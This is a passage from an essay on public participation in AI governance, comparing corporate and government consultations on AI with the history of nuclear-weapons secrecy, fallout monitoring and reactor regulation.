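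The organisers chose among the remaining statements using a measure that protects minorities. Software sorted the participants by voting pattern into two groups, of 708 and 386 people. A statement's score was the share of the first group likely to agree with it multiplied by the share of the second. If 90% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, about 76% of all participants would support it, but its score would be only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% agreement in each.

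This stops a majority from imposing its rules on a minority. But it also leaves out the questions on which people disagree most, which confirms part of Cohen and Suzor's complaint. People easily agree that an AI should be respectful, so the high level of agreement is weak evidence for Huang and colleagues' view that public input could transcend partisan divides. The participants were not asked to choose between two good principles that conflict, and Huang and colleagues admit that the constitution left such trade-offs to the model.

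The final constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's own, and about half the concepts in the two overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour than bad. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. During training, an AI compared two possible answers and picked the one that better fit a principle, and those choices became training data.

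The two models had almost identical abilities. The public model scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge and Anthropic's scored 72.4%. On school mathematics they scored 85.6% and 85.2%. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives it too little information. Human raters found the two about equally helpful. Anthropic's model seems to have had a small advantage on harmlessness of 22 Elo points, which means raters would prefer it about 53% of the time.

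The models did answer some questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public model refused more often on questions about political opinions, and its answers matched Americans' answers slightly less closely across all political leanings. Nobody directly measured how well either model followed its constitution.

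These results show that public input need not make a model worse, but they don't show that the public gained any power. Anthropic trained the public model for research and later added one principle, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of a model it released, Claude 3. Anthropic was free to adopt all 95 ideas or none. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address a company's organisational or governance decisions, and that their work could do harm by distracting people from those decisions.

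### What OpenAI and Meta asked

OpenAI began with a grant programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, which in 2023 chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to build prototypes for gathering public views on AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes citizen deliberation, thinks OpenAI should have asked how to democratically develop systems like its own, instead of asking how those systems could improve democracy.

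In 2025 OpenAI consulted people about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. All could read English, and roughly a third lived in the United States. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants and the model agreed about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

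The 80% agreement between the ranking model and the participants is less reassuring than it sounds, because random rankings would agree half the time if OpenAI compared the answers two at a time. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model had learned from earlier data on human preferences. The model may therefore have agreed with the participants partly by predicting what people like rather than by applying the Model Spec.

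OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, some written by a researcher and some by an AI model. After an internal review, it adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside. It did not check the final proposals with the participants. OpenAI also lists legitimacy as a concern, because people may find a largely automated process hard to understand.

OpenAI had one good reason not to adopt every preference. A person who approves of a single persuasive political message is not judging what would happen if a model wrote millions of them. But OpenAI had designed the exercise so that participants saw only single answers. In February 2025 it had said that it wanted "much more broad public input" than its pilot studies with around 1,000 people, but the exercise it reported in August was about the same size.

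Meta's Community Forums came closer to real deliberation, because participants talked to one another in small online groups. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped run the first in 2022, when nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed bullying in Meta's virtual reality. Landemore reports that two later forums on generative AI, in 2023 and 2024, drew more than 1,000 people each. They covered how open chatbots should be with users, how they should handle cultural differences, and how long companies should keep people's data. In the 2023 forum, most participants accepted that a chatbot could draw on past conversations if users knew about it. That is a considered opinion and worth having, but it concerns a product feature.

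### Eighty thousand interviews and an internal constitution

In December 2025 Anthropic consulted far more people, using an AI interviewer to question Claude users. According to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*, 80,508 people in 159 countries answered within seven days. The interviewer asked what they wanted from AI, whether AI had provided it and what scared them. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Anthropic Claude Users Reveal AI Hallucinations as their Top Concern* reports that 27% worried about chatbots' errors, 22% about losing jobs and human autonomy, and about 16% about people thinking less critically.

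Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes its interviews as probably the largest qualitative study ever conducted. But everyone interviewed already used Claude, and a bigger sample does not correct for that. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to its election poll and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, who won 46 of the 48 states. Anthropic's interviews largely missed people who avoid AI because they fear it, or who lost work to it, and they may have the strongest complaint.

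Anthropic says that the interviews "help shape how we build Claude", but they can have had little effect on Claude's new constitution, which the company treats as the "final authority" on how Claude should behave. Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026, a month after the interviews and two months before it released their results. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. Anthropic says that publishing it lets people see which behaviour is intended and give useful feedback. Publication does make the company easier to criticise, but the public could comment on the principles only after Anthropic had written them, whereas in 2023 a thousand people had helped to draft principles for a research model.

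### When governments ask

Government consultations have many of the same faults. In October 2025 Canada gave the public 30 days to comment on a new national AI strategy. CityNews' *Critics, pollsters warn Canadians are wary of AI* (2026) reports that 3 of the 26 questions were about safety and public trust, and the rest about topics such as research, adoption and building Canada's AI industry. In a poll that August, 85% of Canadians had said governments should regulate AI tools to make them ethical and safe.

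Canada's public consultation on its AI strategy drew more than 11,000 submissions. According to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, officials sorted them using models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all companies with an interest in the strategy. The government said the system categorised at least 90% of responses successfully, but did not say how it defined success. With more than 64,000 responses, a 10% error rate would mean about 6,400 were miscategorised. The summary reported worries about privacy, jobs and the environment without saying how many people held them. More than a third of the respondents who named their industry worked in technology.

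More than 160 academics, lawyers and campaign groups signed an open letter rejecting the process. They also announced a rival "people's consultation", which let people write about anything they thought important and accepted submissions until March 2026. The AI minister's office replied that the government had also held roundtables and talked to researchers, unions and civil society. The rival consultation is a good example of contestation because the government did not choose the questions. But its respondents were also self-selected, so it was no more representative than the official one.

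*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examines consultations in three other countries. The United States asked nine main questions and 52 sub-questions about whether companies should release models that anyone can download and modify, and received 326 comments. Colombia allowed just over a week for comments on a draft plan for adopting AI and received 73 responses, more than half of them from academics. It published the final plan six days later and kept the draft's structure and content. Australia did more, allowing two months for comments and holding a virtual town hall with 345 participants. It received 510 submissions and published a response explaining that submissions had influenced its decision to set up a temporary group of expert advisers.

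Aaronson and Moreno conclude that all three governments informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but that none was truly responsive. That judgment seems slightly harsh on Australia. Their method also relies on government records, and officials can be persuaded without recording it. The American report recommended against restricting downloadable models for now. Many commenters had wanted this, but officials might have reached the same view without them.

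The American case also shows why a consultation may have little force unless participants can challenge the outcome. When a US agency proposes a binding rule, the law requires it to invite comments, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency fails to answer the significant ones. The request for comments on downloadable models was for a report to the White House, not a rule, so commenters had no such recourse. Participants in a company's consultation have even less protection, because they cannot go to court if Anthropic, for example, overlooks their votes on Polis.

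The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign by outside organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, to give the public a place in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum in which governments discuss AI. It launched a white paper around the Dialogue's meeting in Geneva in July 2026, and then sent recommendations for including citizens in the next one. Because no company runs the campaign, it can't be accused of shielding one from criticism, but governments have no obligation to act on what its community assemblies say.

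### How much power changes hands

The Democracy Levels framework in *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to compare these exercises by how much of a decision an authority, such as a company, has handed to a democratic process. The idea comes from the levels of automation for self-driving cars, which describe how much of the driving the machine has taken over.

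| Level | What the public process does | Example: rules for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules |
| 1 | Informs the decision | The public gives its views and the company interprets them |
| 2 | Writes a decision that takes effect by default | The public's rules apply unless the company vetoes them under a procedure it set beforehand |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must adopt the rules if it legally and technically can |
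| 4 | Starts automatically | A binding process begins whenever the company plans to release a new model |
| 5 | Controls how and when the process is used | Public bodies that check one another decide which rules to reopen, and how |

Ovadya and colleagues put Collective Constitutional AI at level 1. It would have reached level 2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would merge, reword, and accept or reject the statements, and level 3 if the company had promised to adopt the result. They also put Meta's Community Forums at level 1, because the forums only inform the company's policies and products. OpenAI's 2025 exercise also belongs at level 1, since an internal review could reject anything the participants wanted.

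A company can give up more power than this. Ovadya and colleagues put the Meta Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts at level 4 because they bind the company and happen regularly. But the board is a body of experts that Meta did not design to represent the public, and its broader policy advice is not binding. When Meta consulted a representative sample of people about AI, it did not give them the power to make decisions.

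The organisers of such exercises reply that pilots have to come before binding power. Ovadya and colleagues argue that companies and the public both need practice, and that taking on too much at once can backfire. If participants are badly informed or unrepresentative, a binding process only commits the company to a bad decision. This is a fair point about Collective Constitutional AI. Few people would want a company to be legally bound by its result, because participants voted on statements without discussing them, saw no examples of how a model behaves, and never had to weigh one principle against another.

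Ovadya and colleagues also answer critics who would leave everything to binding law. They argue that companies understand their own systems better than regulators do and can act faster, and that some governments are less democratic than a well-run assembly would be. These arguments support public processes inside companies as an addition to law, and Ovadya and colleagues agree that government action is crucial. Two of them worked at Meta and several others at organisations that promote or run such processes, so they have an interest in seeing more of these processes. However, their framework also makes it easier to catch a company that exaggerates.

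The reply about pilots was more convincing in 2023 than it is now. If pilots lead to public power, later exercises should reach higher levels than earlier ones. Anthropic's constitution seems to have dropped instead, from level 1 for the research model in 2023 to near level 0 in January 2026. A company could show good faith at little risk by making one small decision binding. For example, it could draft two versions of its rules on political topics and promise in advance to use whichever one a well-informed assembly chooses.

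Even that would not answer Lovely's objection, because a process that fully controls how a chatbot behaves may still have no say in whether the company trains a more powerful model. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that the case for sharing power is strongest when a decision affects outsiders who can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost. They give the safety thresholds for releasing more capable models as one example. By the organisers' own criteria, companies have been asking the public about the wrong decisions.

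## Nuclear weapons and power under secrecy

Before August 1945 the American public was not consulted about the atomic bomb, even for show, because it did not know the government was building one. Dahl later complained that nuclear decisions had stayed with a small group of guardians. Decades of mistrust followed, between the United States and the Soviet Union and between American citizens and the agency in charge of atomic energy. Secrecy may have caused this mistrust or only accompanied it, since a weapon that could destroy a city would have frightened people even if it had been built openly.

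### Physicists who stopped publishing

Two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Europe for New York, realised that it might make a bomb possible, and in spring 1939 he asked his colleagues to stop publishing their findings. When some refused, according to Aidinoff and Kaiser's *We've Been Here Before*, he suggested that physicists still submit papers to journals, so that the date of receipt settled who had discovered what first, but that editors hold back the dangerous ones until they were safe to print. He could not enforce either plan. In April a group in Paris published measurements suggesting that a chain reaction would work, and a week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission.

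Szilard had more success with individuals. He persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish results showing that graphite worked well in a reactor (Ord, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, 2022). German scientists had measured graphite wrongly, so they depended on heavy water, which was scarce and came from plants that the Allies could sabotage. Fermi's silence probably helped but may not have been decisive, because Soviet physicists published accurate figures for graphite in a prominent journal and the Germans seem to have missed them.

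The Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that American papers on fission had almost stopped. They took this as confirmation that the Americans were working on a bomb, and pressed their own government harder. Ord dates this to 1940, but in the best-known version, a young physicist called Georgy Flerov noticed the gap in early 1942 and wrote to Stalin about it.

It is doubtful that the missing papers changed much. A Soviet spy in London had already sent Moscow a summary of Britain's bomb research in September 1941. Even in 1943, the Soviet project had only about 20 scientists. Stalin turned it into a crash programme in August 1945, within weeks of Hiroshima. If American secrecy had been the main cause of the Soviet effort, the largest expansion should have come when Moscow learned that the Americans were hiding something, rather than after Hiroshima showed that the bomb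 worked.

### Secrets kept from Congress

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, let each worker know only what the job required. Under this rule, called compartmentalisation, most of the roughly 125,000 people employed at the peak did not know what they were making. The historian Alex Wellerstein argues in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013) that secrecy also removed almost all accountability. He reports that the science administrator Vannevar Bush told President Roosevelt it would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" to defend the budget before a congressional committee, so the early money came from funds that Roosevelt could spend at his discretion. Bush guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million, but it cost about $2 billion.

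The project's purpose changed, as did its cost. Many of the scientists had joined to deter Hitler from using a German bomb. By the time Germany surrendered without one, the planners assumed that the United States would use its bombs on Japan. Fewer than a dozen people had any part in that policy. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned after learning in late 1944 that Germany had no serious bomb project, and officials made him promise not to tell his colleagues why.

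When Harry Truman was a senator, he was one of several politicians officials told to stop asking about the project. He received his first full briefing on it on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after he became president. Wellerstein writes in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that the meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes, and he doubts that anyone could have absorbed so much new material in that time.

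Secrecy also made Groves hard to contradict. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how he won arguments by pointing out that his opponents had not seen the evidence. He believed the American monopoly would last many years, and Truman believed him. Bush and Szilard thought the Soviet Union could find enough uranium to build a bomb fairly soon, but the secrecy rules kept them from making their case. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

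The same secrecy rules also hurt the armed forces, because military planners did not know how many bombs their own government had. In January 1946 they planned a nuclear attack on 17 Soviet cities that called for 196 bombs, including reserves. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. This is some of the best evidence that secrecy itself did harm, because the bomb's destructive power can't explain the planners' ignorance.

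A few scientists also took a risk on behalf of the whole world without telling anyone. In 1942 Edward Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea, which would have killed everyone. After more calculations, he and his colleagues concluded that this was impossible. They were right, but Ord points out that nobody outside the project checked their work, and that they had a reason to want this answer. Arguably, no single country, let alone a handful of physicists, should have decided that the checking was thorough enough.

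This secrecy kept information from Congress more effectively than from Stalin. By one Soviet estimate, spies supplied about 10,000 typed pages on the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed on a detailed design of the plutonium bomb. Ord cites estimates that the spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years.

### The failure to share control

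On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published an account of how it had made the bombs, known as the Smyth Report. Groves had commissioned it so that scientists leaving the project would know what they could discuss, and so that he could prosecute anyone who said more. The first printing mentioned by mistake that by-products of fission can stall a reactor, and the sentence was removed from the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and realized from the deletion that the problem was important.

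Some insiders had wanted to tell the Soviet Union much earlier. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed bringing it in as a partner to prevent an arms race. Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill rejected the idea. Ord thinks that, in hindsight, the plan had little downside, since Soviet spies were already collecting the secrets it would have shared.

In June 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago led by James Franck warned the secretary of war against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. *The Franck Report* (1945) argues that a country that had secretly prepared such a weapon and suddenly used it would find it hard to persuade others that it wanted to abolish such weapons. The group preferred to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or a barren island in front of foreign observers. Manhattan Project officials inked out some sentences in every copy of the report, according to a note with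 a transcription of the original. Some of these sentences contained no technical secrets, only the political argument that a surprise attack could ruin the chance of an international agreement.

Henry Stimson, the secretary of war who received the report, came to a similar view after the war. His *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945) recommended a direct offer to Moscow to stop making bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. He predicted that if the United States negotiated with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet distrust would grow and Stalin would try even harder to build his own. Stimson's argument is more about exclusion than secrecy, since the Soviet Union already knew that the bomb existed and resented having no share in it.

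In February 1946 news broke that Soviet spies had operated in Canada and the United States, and public support for sharing control of atomic energy fell. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Groves may have leaked the story, although the FBI could also have done so. This was partly a case of disclosure increasing mistrust, because someone released the alarming part of a secret and withheld the rest.

In March 1946, an American committee proposed that an international authority should manage the dangerous stages of nuclear production. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June, with penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and the talks failed.

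The historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko give the main rival explanation. According to Times Higher Education's 2009 review of their book, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, they agree that the spy stories made it politically impossible for Truman to trust Stalin. But they think the bomb itself mattered most, because neither government could accept even a 1% chance that the other would cheat. The reviewer adds that Moscow had no equivalent of Stimson, and that Stalin was determined to have the bomb at any cost.

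Both explanations can be partly true, as a change to the stag hunt example shows. Suppose that holding back together is still worth 10 and racing 4, but holding back alone is now worth −590 because it means facing a nuclear-armed enemy without a bomb. If a government is 99% confident that its rival will hold back, holding back is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 590 = 4, the same as racing. The weapon determines how confident each side must be before it is worth holding back, and secrecy affects how confident each side is. More openness in 1946 might have raised each side's confidence from 20% to 70%, but that would still have been far too low.

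### Knowledge that was "born secret"

The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 moved the nuclear programme from the army to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, but kept much of the wartime secrecy. Ordinarily, a document is classified only if an official decides that it is dangerous. Under the Act, categories of information about nuclear weapons and materials were "born secret", or classified from the moment anyone thought of them until officials released them. The government has claimed that this rule covers even ideas private citizens work out for themselves. In 1979 it obtained a court order stopping *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had put together mostly from public sources. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

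Aidinoff and Kaiser argue that officials also used classification to silence critics, whose lawyers often could not see the evidence against them. The best-known victim was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos and later advised the commission. In 1949 he opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the commission held a closed hearing on his loyalty, and his lawyer, who lacked a security clearance, had to leave the room when secret matters came up. The commission took away Oppenheimer's clearance, which ended his influence on policy. In 2022 the US energy secretary annulled the decision, calling the process flawed.

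The anti-communism of the time explains much of this. Congressional investigators also ruined the careers of screenwriters and schoolteachers who had never seen a nuclear secret. But Aidinoff and Kaiser say that anti-communist investigations affected young nuclear physicists disproportionately, more than people in any other academic discipline, which suggests that secrecy made the persecution worse. Secrecy also deprived the public of expert critics while the government was deciding whether to build bombs hundreds of times more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima.

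### Fallout and baby teeth

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos had predicted an explosion equal to 5 million tons of TNT, but it was about three times as large because the physicists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. Radioactive fallout fell on more than 200 Marshall Islanders and on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of the crew died that September. At the end of March the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told reporters that the boat must have been well inside the danger area, although it had been outside the boundary the commission had announced. He also said that the islanders seemed well and happy.

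The commission was just as reassuring at home. In a 1955 booklet, it told people living near its Nevada test site that their best course was not to worry about fallout. When Utah ranchers sued over thousands of sheep that had died after tests in 1953, government witnesses blamed poor feeding and the ranchers lost. In 1982 the judge who had heard the case ruled that the government had deceived his court, but an appeals court overturned that ruling. The National Cancer Institute and other researchers have since estimated that radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests may have caused about 49,000 thyroid cancers, with a range from 11,000 to 212,000.

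In St. Louis, scientists and residents measured fallout themselves. Strontium-90, one of its most worrying ingredients, behaves chemically like calcium. It falls on grass, cows eat the grass, and children who drink the milk build the strontium into their bones and teeth. A baby tooth forms around the time of birth and falls out six or more years later, so a lost tooth can show how much strontium the child and its mother took in years earlier. From December 1958, the Baby Tooth Survey asked parents to post their children's teeth with details such as date of birth and whether the child had drunk breast milk or formula. Each child got a badge in return. The organisers collected about 300,000 teeth by 1970.

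The commission was already studying strontium-90 through Project Sunshine, which began in 1953 and measured the substance in human bones from around the world, including those of babies. Officials hid the project's purpose from many of the people who supplied the bones, and nobody asked most of the families for permission. The project's scientists began publishing results in the late 1950s, so the St. Louis survey was not the only source of information. But parents in the St. Louis survey knew its purpose and chose to take part, and its organizers did not also run the bomb tests.

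The first results, published in *Science* in November 1961, showed that strontium-90 levels had risen in children born in the early 1950s as testing increased. In 1963 Eric Reiss, a doctor who had helped found the survey, described its findings to a Senate committee. That August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. When President Kennedy presented the treaty on television, he spoke of children with cancer in their bones.

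The evidence that the survey caused the treaty is weak, although this sequence has made it a favourite example of public information changing government policy. Negotiations on a test ban had opened in Geneva in October 1958, before the first tooth arrived. Fallout was one of four reasons Kennedy gave for the treaty, along with reducing tension, stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and slowing the arms race. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also given both governments a strong new reason to agree on something.

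The survey's most famous finding also came too late to influence Kennedy or the Senate. Children born around 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their baby teeth as children born before large-scale testing. They did not begin to lose those teeth until about 1969. In 1963 the survey could cover only children born up to about 1957.

There is better evidence that public concern about fallout in general had an effect. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later gave more credit for the treaty to the chemist Linus Pauling and the campaign groups Women Strike for Peace and SANE than to arms-control officials. That is one man's recollection, but he was in a good position to know. The survey gave these campaigners local evidence about children, which was harder to dismiss than a national average.

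The treaty's terms also fit this account. It banned the tests that put strontium in milk but still allowed underground tests, and the United States went on to conduct more tests underground than it had above ground. However, the difficulty of verification could explain these terms equally well. Both sides could detect explosions in the air from a distance, but underground tests were hard to distinguish from earthquakes, and the Soviet Union would not accept as many inspections as the Americans wanted. The survey probably strengthened support for a treaty that governments wanted for several other reasons.

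### Promoting reactors and policing them

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors. It told the Atomic Energy Commission to both encourage the new industry and keep it safe. These duties often conflicted, since a frank warning about safety could discourage the investors the commission was trying to attract.

In 1964 the commission began updating a study of the worst accident a reactor could have. Reactors had become larger, and the new estimates of the damage were higher. According to one draft, the disaster could affect an area the size of Pennsylvania. The commission decided not to publish a report and released the papers only in 1973, when critics threatened to sue. In public hearings that began in 1972, lawyers for environmental groups questioned the commission's own experts and found that some doubted whether the emergency cooling systems would work.

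Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in October 1974. It gave safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to another agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. One reason was that the commission had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, a conflict the hearings had made hard to ignore. But the 1973 oil crisis had also convinced politicians that the country needed one agency to develop every kind of energy. Secrecy damaged the commission's reputation, but it may not have been enough to cause its abolition.

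Secrecy explains even less of what happened to the industry. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, but orders then collapsed, and utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered after that year. The likeliest causes are rising construction costs and interest rates, along with slower growth in electricity demand than expected. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island can't have started the decline, because it happened in March 1979. A general loss of public support can't have started it either, because about six in ten Americans still wanted more nuclear plants in a 1975 Harris poll.

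But cost and distrust are hard to separate completely. Opponents who no longer believed the regulators went to court, and the delays made reactors more expensive. After Three Mile Island, new safety rules forced utilities to rebuild parts of nearly finished plants. Some of the cost therefore came from safety problems that a franker regulator might have dealt with earlier.

### France

Secrecy does not inevitably lead to lasting opposition, or France should have had more opposition than the United States. In March 1974 the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced a huge programme of reactors without a vote in parliament. The state electricity company, EDF, built most of them to a few standard designs, and by the end of the century nuclear power supplied about three-quarters of the country's electricity.

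In 1977 tens of thousands of people marched against an experimental reactor at Creys-Malville in France, and a police grenade killed one of them. Residents of Plogoff in Brittany fought a planned nuclear power station so fiercely that François Mitterrand cancelled it after he became president in 1981. But he continued most of the nuclear programme, and the national protest movement faded.

The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared anti-nuclear movements in four democracies in 1986 and attributed the outcome in France to the structure of the state. American opponents could use the courts, Congress, state governments and licensing hearings. France's powerful central government offered few such openings and could carry out its plans despite protests. If he is right, many French people may have concluded that opposing the programme was pointless, so weaker opposition there does not show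 that they were content.

Cost is another explanation. France had little oil or gas of its own, so reactors offered it an energy independence that Americans, with plenty of coal, needed less. Standard designs and a single builder also kept costs from rising as fast as in the United States. French voters therefore judged a programme that delivered what the government had promised, while American customers often paid for plants that were late, over budget or never finished.

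Accidents only partly explain the difference. Fuel melted at France's Saint-Laurent nuclear plant in 1969 and again in 1980, but neither accident changed national policy. The American accident at Three Mile Island was more serious, and television covered it around the world. Less publicity may have protected the French industry for a time. But after Chernobyl in 1986, many people believed that French officials had played down the fallout reaching France, and activists set up their own laboratory to measure radiation, much as St. Louis residents had used teeth to measure it.

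So a government can build a dangerous technology with little public debate and still win acceptance if it delivers cheap power and avoids a catastrophe. This acceptance is a form of descriptive legitimacy that rests mostly on output. It does not establish that Messmer had the right to commit the country to nuclear power without asking parliament, and people would have judged the same secrecy very differently if one of the reactors had contaminated Lyon.

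### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a government programme to use AI in scientific research, with an order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's.

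In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) want America to lead in AI but think the Manhattan Project is the wrong model. They prefer the Apollo programme, which took a similar share of national income, about 0.4% a year, but was civilian and largely public. They argue that a secret military project would make the public suspicious and provoke China into a race that America might lose. To show the harm lost trust can do, they point to nuclear power, which by their count has killed only 11 people in the United States but suffered from its association with bombs and from fear of radiation. France does not fit this argument well, because it had nuclear weapons and a closed civil programme and still built more than 50 reactors. Apollo was also part of a race, and Wellerstein notes that many Americans at the time thought it was extravagant propaganda.

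Wellerstein wrote in 2013 about people who wanted a Manhattan Project for anything from cancer to solar power, and he did not discuss AI. He thinks another such project could be justified only by a threat as grave as a Nazi atomic bomb seemed to be. Supporters of a secret AI project could say that a hostile state with superintelligence would be such a threat. But the original threat turned out to be mostly imaginary. Germany decided against a full bomb programme in 1942, but the Americans did not find this out in time for it to matter, and their project continued for three years. A government should at least have good evidence that its rival is racing before it starts another such project.

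Even at Los Alamos, with guards and wartime censorship, key ideas reached the Soviet Union within roughly two months to two years. Ord concludes that if AI secrets leak at that rate, a developer that plans to build a powerful system first and make it safe afterwards will have almost no time to do so before rivals catch up. Safety work therefore has to happen during development. His account of the 1942 calculations also supports outside review of any claim that a system can't cause a catastrophe, since American weapons scientists later badly miscalculated the Castle Bravo test after much more study.

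Aidinoff and Kaiser are more worried about what secrecy does to politics. They accept that some nuclear information had to stay secret, but say the system grew until it blocked legitimate research and stifled debate. They also think scientists can't protect the public by policing themselves. Szilard's voluntary ban failed, and the FBI soon began investigating the physicists who lobbied for civilian control after the war. Aidinoff and Kaiser therefore want people outside the research community to take part in regular reviews of AI.

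The nuclear analogy fails in several ways. Groves hid a weapon with one customer, while AI companies sell their products to hundreds of millions of people, who can see much of what the products do. Rivals already know that AI projects exist and don't have to infer it from missing journal papers. Ord also hoped AI would escape the arms-race pressure because the world was not on the brink of total war, though the rivalry with China has since narrowed that difference.

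The most important difference is that a stolen AI model is easier to use than a stolen bomb design. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* points out that knowledge of how to build the bomb spread quickly despite secrecy, yet only nine countries have one. A bomb design is useless without enriched uranium or plutonium, and separating uranium took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget. Someone who copies a trained AI model has the finished product and needs only computers to run it. The case for guarding a model's files is therefore stronger than the case for guarding most nuclear physics was. But that case does not extend to a company's safety rules, test results or accidents, which are closer to what the Atomic Energy Commission hid about reactors and fallout.

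### Separating secrecy from the bomb

The best way to find out what secrecy added to the arms race would be to compare periods with the same weapons but different levels of secrecy. The "missile gap" comes close. In the late 1950s American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, far more than the United States. By autumn 1961 satellite photographs had helped to show that it had only about four ready to use, against several dozen American ones. If secrecy had been driving the arms race, the United States should then have cut back, but Kennedy still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. This suggests that the weapons and the politics around them could sustain the buildup even with less secrecy. However, Congress and the air force had by then committed themselves to a large programme, and they might have chosen a smaller one if they had known the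 truth in 1957.

It is hard to judge how much secrecy added to the mistrust between the governments, because we don't know how Stalin would have answered an offer like the ones Bohr and Stimson proposed. Washington made no such offer until the bomb was public and the alliance was breaking down. Soviet records could still help if they showed officials asking for more money because the Americans had excluded them, or arguing that a real partnership would make a Soviet bomb unnecessary. But what historians have found of Stalin's thinking suggests that he would have wanted a bomb anyway.

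The effect on citizens would be easier to measure, because some communities learned about a danger when it arose and others only after officials had hidden it for years. In 1986 the US government published 19,000 pages on Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington state. They showed that the plant had released large amounts of radioactive iodine in the 1940s and 1950s, including a deliberate release in 1949. Researchers would need surveys of trust from before and after that disclosure, both near Hanford and in places where people received similar doses but knew about them at the time. If trust fell much further near Hanford, the concealment would be the likely cause, since the doses were similar.

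## Surveillance and biological weapons under secrecy

Congress barely oversaw the Manhattan Project. Since the 1970s it has overseen American spying by letting a few legislators and judges review secret programmes on the public's behalf. If that is an adequate substitute for public consent, a government could legitimately run a dangerous AI project without telling voters much about it. The best-documented test is the collection of Americans' telephone records, which all three branches of government had approved before Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows what can happen when no outsider is allowed to check a secret programme.

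### What the Church Committee found

In December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. In response, the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. The committee spent 1975 and early 1976 going through the intelligence agencies' files. Its *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) is mainly about how a government can protect people's security without taking away their liberties.

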